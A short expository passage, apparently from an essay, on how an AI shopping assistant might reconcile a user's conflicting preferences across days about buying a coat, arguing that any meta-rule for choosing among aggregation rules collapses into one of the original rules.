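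Asking the selves which rule to follow leads to the same problem, because the assistant still needs a way to combine their answers. If they care only about what happens to the coat, Sunday's self will favour a rule that refuses it, Tuesday's a rule that buys it and Wednesday's a rule that holds the order. Letting the first self or the present self choose the rule results in rule by that self. A majority of the three would choose majority voting, because it holds the order. Averaging their preferences favours a rule that buys the coat, as averaging itself does. Using any of the four rules to choose a rule therefore selects either that same rule or another with the same result.

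A developer could let people choose a rule when they first set up the assistant, before any conflict arises. Many users would probably find that fair. But on the night they want the coat, the assistant would still have to favor either the earlier self, by following that rule, or the present self, by letting them change it.
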